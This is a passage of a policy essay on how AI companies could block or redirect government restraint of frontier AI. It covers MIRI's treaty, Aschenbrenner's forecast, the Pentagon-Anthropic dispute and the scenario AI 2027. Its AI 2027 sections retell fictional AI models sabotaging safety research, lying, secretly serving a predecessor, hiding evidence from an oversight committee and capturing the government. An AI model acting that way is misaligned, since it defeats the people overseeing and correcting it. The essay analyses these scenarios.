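The agreement might benefit some companies. Operators of large data centres would get new tenants when smaller clusters had to move. Developers of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could also benefit, because nobody could lawfully train a rival. The developer with the best model when the agreement took effect could keep its lead for decades, with stronger protection from new competitors than licensing gave the truckers Stigler studied. A developer that expected to be ahead might support the agreement and lobby mainly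 over its starting date.

### From the first talks to an American law

An American president could keep the plan from starting by never proposing talks, and *Plan A* depends on a similar decision. Scher and colleagues try to make the first step easy. They describe a staged path, as one possibility and not a recommendation, in which the two countries begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips. The countries later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The early stages would cost companies almost nothing and would give officials information they now have to get from the companies.

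A slow approach also gives companies plenty of warning. Since the agreement lets them keep models they have already trained, they would have good reason to train the largest ones they could before it took effect. This could make the agreement harder to accept. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If companies train models that can do such research, inspectors will also have to control how people use them. The restrictions would then affect products companies already sell, and the companies would fight harder.

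Negotiations would give companies many small chances to weaken the treaty. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and leave important definitions, including what counts as an AI chip, to unwritten annexes. Negotiators would need experts on chips and AI training, many of whom work for the affected companies. A narrow definition could exempt a whole class of hardware without attracting public attention.

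AI companies could oppose the agreement without publicly defending superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI and risks leaking sensitive information to foreign inspectors. A senator who has never taken money from an AI company might vote against it for either reason.

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 votes against a treaty are always enough to defeat it. Climate policy shows that opposition can matter long before a vote on the treaty itself. In July 1997, as industry groups campaigned against a climate treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. MIRI's agreement would bind China as tightly as the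 United States, which addresses the first objection, but senators could still object to the economic cost.

A president could avoid the two-thirds rule, because Congress can approve some international agreements by simple majorities in both houses and presidents can conclude others on their own authority. Scher and colleagues don't specify which route they mean. An agreement made by the president alone is the quickest, and the easiest for companies to outlast. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement that way in 2016, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A halt that may be needed for decades would have to last through many more elections.

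Whichever route the president chose, Congress would probably also have to pass a law to punish companies that broke the rules and authorise an agency to enforce them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1998 act that made American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. That precedent should worry them, because Congress did not pass the act until about 18 months after the convention took effect, even though the main chemical trade association supported the convention. The act also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. International inspectors did not begin visiting American commercial plants until 2000, three years after the convention took effect.

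MIRI's agreement allows 120 days for registering chips, and an appendix places inspectors at the largest data centres on the first day. If a company delayed the American implementing law by one session of Congress, the United States could miss both deadlines, and China would then have little reason to meet its own.

Companies could also go to court, especially over the research restrictions. Since 1946, the US government has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but Scher notes that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A developer or university could use the First Amendment to challenge a ban on publishing AI research, and would not need legislators' support to do so.

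The agreement leaves each country to set its own penalties, as long as they are proportionate and deter violations. That wording would not prevent a cut like the one New York made to the RAISE Act's fines. A frontier developer might treat a fine of a few million dollars as a cost of doing business.

### Whether a rival's inspectors would catch a lenient government

Once in force, the agreement would have an unusual protection against industry capture, because Chinese and American inspectors would monitor data centres in each other's countries. An American official who wanted to let a favoured developer exceed the limit at a registered data centre would have to hide the training from Chinese inspectors, who have no prospect of a job at OpenAI and whose government would want to catch the United States cheating. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both governments, so the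 American government couldn't keep an embarrassing report to itself. American inspectors in China could likewise expose local officials who protected a successful company.

The technical body would also be unusually hard to capture through its leadership or funding. Trump could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, but an American president would need China's agreement to remove the body's Director-General. The governments on the council would fund the body, whereas ControlAI suggests that an American regulator could be funded partly by fees from the companies it oversees. Congress could still leave the body short of money by refusing to pay the American share.

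The protection is weakest outside registered facilities. If China suspected that an American company was training a model at a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access within 24 hours. But the November agreement requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States could veto one on its own territory. The book's draft requires only a majority of the 15 members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Requiring consensus makes the agreement easier for the two governments to accept, but it weakens the check on either of them. China would still have satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The agreement protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum.

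The agreement leaves another gap at military sites. It gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter to national security, since neither army would accept more. Frontier developers already work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so a company that wanted to avoid inspectors could offer to do its most advanced work in a classified data centre, and an agency that wanted the next model might agree.

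Research would be even harder to police. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them, but a researcher's own government may sit in on the interview. Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's big question marks. He also worried that both governments might "siphon a bit off to the side" for secret projects staffed by some of their best scientists. His concern was distrust between governments, but most of those scientists work for companies, which would be the obvious contractors for such projects. A government that discovered its rival's project might copy it instead of exposing it.

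Chinese inspectors also could not prevent leniency that the rules allow. The technical body can authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, if neither government objects. American and Chinese developers could both ask for generous exceptions, and each government might accept the other's exceptions in return for its own. If the two governments agreed to raise the threshold, no other country could stop them, whereas under the book's draft they would need at least six more votes on the council.

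Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes their agreement resilient to "short-term pressures to relax thresholds". This is the closest either text comes to discussing industry influence, though they don't identify who would apply the pressure. They are right that a company would have to win over two rival governments to raise the limit. But the same rule makes the limit hard to lower, and a fixed limit would weaken as algorithms improved, just as Aguirre's caps would. The research restrictions should slow this, but they are the hardest part of the agreement to verify. The Director-General could lower the limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, a company that wanted the old limit back would need the support of just one government.

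### Leaving the agreement

Either country may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. American presidents have left treaties without a Senate vote, as Trump did in 2019 with a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A president who opposed the agreement could therefore take the United States out of it in a year, even though the Senate, Congress and the two governments had taken much longer to put it in place.

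The exit terms would discourage some companies from asking for withdrawal. A departing country must remove its registered chips and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them. A company that persuaded a president to withdraw would lose the data centres where it still ran its old models. But the deterrent works only if the departing government complies, and a president who withdraws to restart AI development has no reason to comply. China could respond with sanctions, sabotage or military force, but attacking data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous.

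Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave them out in favor of what they call minimal deterrence. A switch would make withdrawal far less attractive, but it would also let Beijing turn off much of the American AI industry, which would give the companies a very strong argument against the treaty in the Senate.

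## Situational Awareness: a government project that companies join

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) forecasts that the American government will take charge of the country's AI companies and speed up their work on superintelligence, because officials will want it before China has it. MIRI's agreement would instead require the government to stop these companies from building it. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could exist by 2030. He considers proposals to license frontier AI well-intentioned but a "category error", because he can't imagine the United States leaving such a powerful weapon to a startup.

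In his forecast, the state still restrains companies, but by limiting their autonomy. In *The Project*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on the takeover, chief executives can no longer decide alone what to do with superintelligence, and the government keeps the military uses for itself. The companies' core researchers move to a secure site, where they face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

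Aschenbrenner wants a government project mainly for security and for a lead over China. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, so a spy who copies them has the whole model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep China's intelligence services out. A lead would leave room for caution. If safety measurements looked worrying, the people in charge might delay a training run by three months, unless they learned that China was about to catch up.

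### From alarm to merger

Aschenbrenner's forecast begins with officials becoming alarmed, as they did over Covid. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to reach a similar consensus that superintelligence is close. A frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, could speed this up, as could the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would start asking whether the US needs a Manhattan Project for AI.

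Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to respond well to AI, and he compares its likely response to the slow start of the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full American effort didn't begin until December 1941.

The leading labs then "voluntarily" merge. The inverted commas are Aschenbrenner's, and he compares the merger to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress pays trillions for chips and electricity. He doubts that the government will literally nationalise the labs, and expects something closer to its relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture with the labs and the big cloud companies. The project is under way by 2027 or 2028.

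Aschenbrenner expects the companies to develop civilian products from the technology once the most dangerous period is over, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. He offers this to reassure people who like private enterprise, but it would also give companies a good reason to join the project.

### Aschenbrenner's distrust of the companies

Aschenbrenner doesn't trust the labs to guard superintelligence. He calls them startups "with all the usual commercial incentives" and, like Aguirre, fears that competition could push them all to race ahead. Some labs promise to act responsibly when the time comes, but he doesn't know whether Americans can stake their lives on that. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he complains that the labs compare their defences with those of "random tech startups" and can barely keep out amateur hackers.

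Aschenbrenner doesn't apply this distrust to politics. He worries that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, but not that one might hire former officials to negotiate a better contract. *The Project*, including its footnotes, contains nothing about lobbying, campaign money or regulatory capture. He blames official delay on incompetence and poor incentives within government.

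The quotation marks around "voluntarily" suggest that Aschenbrenner expects some reluctance, though he never describes a company refusing. In a footnote he admits that his project would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. He leaves the details for "another day" and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. Omitting those details is reasonable in a forecast, but they would determine whether officials or executives were in charge.

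Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject. After OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he launched his own investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Such a fund would probably benefit if Congress spent trillions on chips and power, which is a reason to check his forecast against other evidence.

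### What defence contractors can demand

American governments have overridden very large companies when they thought national security required it. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917. In 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars, and two years later soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office for defying a federal labour order. Companies have also accepted hard terms, as DuPont did when it built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium works for its costs plus one dollar.

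But DuPont had no plutonium business to lose, whereas a frontier developer would be handing over the technology that nearly all its revenue depends on. Covid is a mixed precedent too. Governors closed businesses that wanted to stay open, which supports Aschenbrenner. But much of the trillions Congress appropriated went to companies, including airlines, and giving an industry money is easier than taking something away from it.

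Companies with something the government needs can bargain even in an emergency. In the summer of 1940, soon after Germany conquered France, American aircraft makers delayed signing military contracts until Congress agreed to relax limits on their profits and let them write off new factories faster. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that a capitalist country preparing for war had to let business make money from it, or business wouldn't work.

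Aschenbrenner takes as his model the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed, which has the same weakness. The Pentagon decides what to buy but has few suppliers to choose from. Since the 1990s, mergers have reduced the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five. In 1971, Congress rescued Lockheed from probable bankruptcy with $250 million in loan guarantees, which passed the Senate by one vote. The Government Accountability Office found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 former senior and procurement officials from the Defense Department in 2019.

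An AI project would probably depend on its contractors even more. The labs would supply a few hundred researchers whom the government couldn't replace, and the cloud companies would supply the chips. The general or official in charge would also need advice on whether a worrying measurement justified a three-month delay. Most people qualified to give that advice would have come from the labs, and many would own shares in them.

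### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to force Anthropic, a frontier developer, to change its terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

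At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defence and also appears in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*.

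Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week, while the Pentagon gave itself six months to do so.

The government soon wanted Anthropic's help again, and may never have stopped wanting it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed the company's chief executive about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was reportedly soon using. Within weeks, the chief executive was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials.

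The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and she blocked the wider bans. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, though a model could still refuse a task because of its training.

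Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

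The dispute supports part of Aschenbrenner's presumption, because it shows that AI companies cannot simply veto what the government does. Officials were willing to defy Anthropic, a company worth $380 billion according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). They also defied much of the technology industry. Four of its trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity.

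But the Pentagon could risk the fight because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic so at the February meeting, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. If the leading labs merged, the government would be negotiating with a single supplier of superintelligence, whose staff it could not replace or easily do without.

Hegseth was also demanding fewer limits on AI, and Anthropic's rivals gained from its exclusion. By contrast, a three-month delay to the project's training would hurt all the companies involved and deny the Pentagon something it wanted, so the dispute is weak evidence that officials would impose such a delay. It is slightly worrying evidence about redirection, because the government used a national security power against the frontier developer that has most often supported regulation. Lin's ruling attributes this to anger at Anthropic's criticism,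 and there is no sign that a competitor arranged it.

The pressure also failed to make Anthropic drop the two restrictions on Claude, although officials could exclude the company from military contracts. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet its valuation had more than doubled by June.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains why using it would have led to a difficult court case. The law clearly lets the government require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. It also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate their services on conditions he considers necessary. Presidents have barely used that allocation power since the Korean War.

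The legal answer would depend on what the government demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. If the government ordered the company to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards, the order would look much more like forcing it to make a new product, and might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour, but it didn't.

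A compulsory merger would go much further than either demand. The original DPA allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The government could still take over a lab if Congress passed a new law, but it would have to compensate the owners. At recent valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost nearly $2 trillion.

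The DPA is more useful to a government when companies are willing to cooperate. It can protect competitors from antitrust lawsuits when they make agreements at the government's request, and the Trump administration used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Labs that wanted to pool their work might value this protection. But the DPA needs regular renewal, which gives companies a chance to ask for narrower powers. Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025, and most of its authorities were due to expire again on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

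### A customer instead of an owner

Governments don't take over every technology their armies need. Tank and missile factories need electricity, but the United States never had a Manhattan Project for it. The United States protects a stealth bomber by guarding the design and the last stages of production, and buys steel and computers on the open market. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls nearly the whole supply chain. An AI Manhattan Project is therefore not inevitable, even if AI becomes as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects.

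Whether the government has to guard a general model depends on how much work it takes to turn the model into a weapon. If the armed forces must add their own secret data, plans and tools, they can protect those and buy the model from a company. The Pentagon was already doing something similar with Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users. But if a model can plan and carry out a major cyberattack without additions, the government has to guard the model itself. The comparison with electricity is also weak on theft, because thieves can copy a model but not a power station.

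Mythos was an early test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Its hacking abilities rival those of state-sponsored groups, according to *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, a 2026 article in The Atlantic by Matteo Wong and Lila Shroff. This is close to one of the shocks that Aschenbrenner thought would bring on the project. American officials considered options ranging from regulatory oversight to nationalisation. By the end of June, they had started using Mythos and set up voluntary testing, but the labs remained separate private companies. His forecast runs to 2028, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that a frightened government may prefer to be the labs' customer, especially when markets and economic growth also depend on AI investment.

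The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the Anthropic dispute brought state control of the labs into public debate. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Altman, whose company would be an obvious member of any merger, called a "close partnership" between governments and AI developers "super important". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that Trump has also spoken warmly of a partnership, which might include partial government ownership. The government could reach such a deal without buying out shareholders or winning a fight over the DPA, so the easiest version of the project to set up would leave the companies with much of their power.

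### Who would write the contract

If officials lack independence, Aschenbrenner's forecast would first go wrong when they negotiate the merger. Companies that found the terms too harsh might block the merger for a while, leaving superintelligence under the private control he fears. But they would have less reason to resist the project than a compute cap, because the project comes with public money, protection from spies and a future civilian market.

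Redirection is the greater danger. The leading lab could accept all these benefits while its own executives continued to run the research, much as OpenBrain benefits from the merger in *AI 2027*. From outside, the result would look like the government project Aschenbrenner predicted. Officials would formally be in command but might have to ask the company whether an order was feasible.

Aschenbrenner offers some safeguards. He expects Congress to be involved, partly to provide checks and balances, and suggests in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Congress could use its control of funding to demand technical staff who hold no shares in the labs and government ownership of the weights. But the same companies lobby Congress, and much of the project would be secret, so voters would struggle to notice a generous contract.

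The government could also keep two competing teams inside the project. It did this with nuclear weapons in 1952, when it opened a second laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. Two teams would preserve some of the bargaining power that Hegseth had over Anthropic, but they would divide the researchers and chips that Aschenbrenner wants to bring together.

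## AI 2027: companies that advise, lobby and share power

Aschenbrenner leaves open who would be in charge of a merged AI project. *AI 2027*, which appeared ten months after his essay, describes one that company executives and government officials run together. Like Aschenbrenner, its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The fictional American company OpenBrain stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors by using each AI model to help build the next. Companies sway the government at almost every stage of the story, whereas Aschenbrenner hardly mentions corporate influence.

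*AI 2027* works forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario shows how some well-informed forecasters expect industry influence to work, though it can't prove that companies will behave this way. Its exact dates matter less than its account of that influence. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI when they published it, but their median estimates were somewhat later. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) adds that nobody associated with the scenario was more than 95 percent sure of transformative AI within twenty years.

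### Advice to the president

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. Agent-2 is almost as good at hacking as the best humans, and thousands of copies can work at once. OpenBrain wants good relations with the executive branch because only the executive branch could still stop it. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. The footnote also lists ways a friendly White House could help OpenBrain, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down its competitors. Overriding state laws was a realistic example, since Trump ordered officials to challenge them eight months after the scenario appeared.

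Someone in the administration then suggests nationalising OpenBrain. A staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 soon afterwards.

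In this episode, the industry influences the president without bribes or threats, through its own people, who already have access to him. Their argument relies on structural power, because the state wants what the companies produce. The argument has some merit, since a government takeover might have driven away the researchers and would probably have come too late to prevent the theft. But the president takes this advice from people who have a stake in his decision.

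Few others can correct them. In January, about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, and only five of those officials work for the AI Safety Institute. In May, some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their influence under new security clearance rules, because they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain has also promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the institute never sees the models OpenBrain uses internally. OpenBrain can weaken this check without lobbying, by choosing a convenient definition.

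### Rivals who want regulation

By July 2027 the other American companies are about six months behind OpenBrain. They realise they are losing and press for immediate rules to slow it down, but OpenBrain has enough support from the president to prevent them. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved human-level AI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. In early safety tests, an outside evaluator had retrained the model to give amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making a bioweapon. OpenBrain keeps the model on its own servers, where terrorists can't easily misuse it, but nobody in government appears to have considered blocking the release.

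The rivals' motives are selfish, but the rules they want might still make everyone safer. In Stigler's trucking example, established carriers benefited from rules that kept out newcomers, whereas in AI 2027 the companies that are behind want rules against the leader. They ask too late, so a plan for state restraint that relies on divisions between companies would have to exploit them before one company becomes indispensable to the president.

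In July, only 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 percent disapprove, but this doesn't help its rivals. The White House responds in August with job training and unemployment insurance, and points to the booming stock market. A month after the trailing companies asked the government to slow OpenBrain down, the White House is also preparing to give their data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

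AI 2027 warns in a footnote that taking the data centres would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. It suggests that the government might buy the executives off by bringing them into the project.

### The leak and the Oversight Committee

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. In September the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging some of their work, and they want to stop using it until they know more. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Officials also worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that its goals may differ from those of the United States.

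In AI 2027, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest intensely. This is one of the scenario's more believable details. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A government that took over a frontier developer would also need its staff to keep working.

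In AI 2027, the White House expands OpenBrain's defence contract to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. The White House tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but now has proper oversight, although the company's executives help decide what the committee will do.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. This compromise would weaken the measure the researchers asked for while appearing to take them seriously.

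The story splits into two endings at this point. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in one and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two changed votes. AI 2027 doesn't specify how the executives and officials vote. If each group had five seats, even a unanimous group of officials would need at least one executive's vote to slow the project down.

### If the race continues

In the race ending, OpenBrain applies a few quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that secretly works for Agent-4. Agent-5 learns what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. The committee soon gives Agent-5 more freedom, including permission to lobby the government for OpenBrain.

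The scenario's plainest case of a company blocking state restraint comes when China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders prevail in a single conversation with the president. They ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 by December 2027, and nearly everyone with access does so for hours every day. Agent-5 trades favours among politicians much as a human lobbyist would. By 2030 its successor has captured the government and the media so thoroughly that it can build factories almost anywhere. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

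In *AI 2027*, ordinary industry influence is enough to disable the American government, even without superhuman persuasion. An appendix explains that Agent-5 engages in "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", and that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at them than a typical corporate lobbyist. Kokotajlo has since described the government in the scenario as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and said that a competent one would act differently.

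The claim about a typical lobbyist probably goes too far. Human lobbyists have opponents, and they don't usually advise the officials on every side of an argument or control the evidence those officials see. Agent-5 gets much of its power from its position. Still, OpenBrain's executives win over the president in November without any obvious help from Agent-5.

### Buying off the rivals

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and their own fears lead the committee members to vote the other way. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who help establish that Agent-4 has been lying, and the company shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. But it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent starts to catch up.

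In November 2027, the president negotiates with OpenBrain's domestic rivals to protect the American lead. The rivals' leaders want to keep their power and don't trust OpenBrain's safety record. They agree to a "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five trailing companies' work on human-level AI and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

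OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. American companies together have about 70 percent, so OpenBrain's share of the country's total grows from less than a third to more than two-thirds. OpenBrain also goes from having twice as much computing power as DeepCent to having five times as much.

This is a clear case of redirection. The state ends five companies' most advanced projects and gives their machines to OpenBrain, the company whose AI caused the alarm. OpenBrain's executives must now share control with officials and former competitors, but the restraint falls mainly on the rivals. After the safety scandal, OpenBrain has two and a half times the computing power it had before.

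The deal works only because the losing companies cooperate. According to another footnote, they don't sue, and they accept token payments instead of demanding astronomical prices. In exchange, their leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The president thus keeps the companies from blocking the deal by offering their executives power instead of money. This is clever, but it gives the industry a permanent place inside the body that is supposed to control it.

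### Who the committee answers to

The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. Members can also read one another's conversations with the AIs, so nobody can secretly use one to plot against the rest.

These rules protect the members from each other but give Congress and the public no say. In an interview with Lawfare, one of the scenario's writers said the committee ends up in control because it decides the AIs' goals. AI 2027 says in an appendix that the committee could plausibly either give up its power eventually or keep it for good.

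The committee slows down once but doesn't stay cautious for long. In February 2028 an AI adviser presents the president with several strategies, including a compromise with China that would allow more time. After consulting his advisers and the committee, he chooses "We win, they lose". A footnote attributes the slogan to Marc Andreessen and calls him a "billionaire lobbyist". Andreessen later helped fund Leading the Future.

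Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only about four months later than in the race ending, which is hardly a pause by ControlAI's standard of 20 years. The delay matters in the story because OpenBrain uses it to build an AI that does what the committee wants.

In May the public gets a smaller version of the new AI, with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. Before the presidential election in November, the committee gives both major parties equal access to AI campaign advice, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might expose any favouritism. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily.

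### A business plan for OpenAI?

*AI 2027* states in its introduction and two appendices that neither of its endings is a recommendation, though it favors slowing down over racing. The same team published its recommendations later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

One critic nevertheless reads the scenario as close to an investor pitch for OpenAI. OpenBrain resembles OpenAI, its American competitors hardly appear, and nearly every uncertain question about the technology gets the answer OpenAI's investors would like. In the slowdown ending, the government closes OpenBrain's competitors and lets it take over their staff and hardware. The critic argues that Kokotajlo absorbed OpenAI's view of the world during his years there, even though he left on bad terms, but doesn't accuse anyone of taking money to write the scenario.

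Defenders reply that most of the writers never worked at an AI company and that Kokotajlo held similar views before he joined one. He also risked losing millions of dollars in OpenAI shares to keep his right to criticise the company. Defenders also argue that the story would work equally well with another developer in OpenBrain's place, and that the rivals' leaders join the project with real power instead of disappearing.

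The defenders are more convincing about motive, because a pitch to investors would not normally include an ending in which the company's product kills people. But the critic is right about who benefits from the slowdown, and the numbers in the scenario support this. Although the scenario was written with good intentions, a real company could still propose the same merger and cite safety as the reason.

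The critic also complains that the race with China dominates the story and makes a pause look dangerous. Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read AI 2027, was later asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A defender was encouraged that Vance took the question seriously, given that Washington had worried about competition with China for more than a decade. The exchange suggests that an official can accept the warning about AI and still be persuaded by the argument against restraint that the industry favours most.

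### How much depends on luck

The slowdown ending also depends on many things going right. A whistleblower has to leak the memo while people can still act on it. Agent-4 has to leave enough evidence for weaker AIs to notice, and AI 2027 acknowledges that such scheming could easily go undetected. Two votes on the committee have to go the right way, the new safety methods have to work within months, and five chief executives have to give up their independence in exchange for seats at another company.

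AI 2027 largely accepts this criticism. Its hopeful ending starts from a difficult situation and describes the most likely way humans might stay in control. AI 2027 says this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and depends on "luck, rude awakenings, pivots" and virtuous people winning power struggles. That is reasonable for a hopeful forecast, but AI 2027 also says that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something similar, and a company that is really planning for this ending would be relying on the same luck.

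Some of that luck is political. The public is angry about AI throughout 2027, but its anger affects OpenBrain only after the leak, when it happens to coincide with fear inside the White House. In the race ending, the same leak and anger lead only to a few quick fixes.

### What the scenario leaves out

AI 2027, including its footnotes and appendices, depicts lobbyists, friendly advisers and executives who bargain with the president, but no election spending. Nobody funds a super PAC or threatens to support a legislator's opponent, even though two chapters cover the 2028 election. This is partly because the decisive events take place from February to November 2027, between congressional elections, so money could influence them only through politicians already in office. Congress also does very little in the story. In a slower version, it would have time to pass laws, and the industry would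 have time to spend money opposing them.

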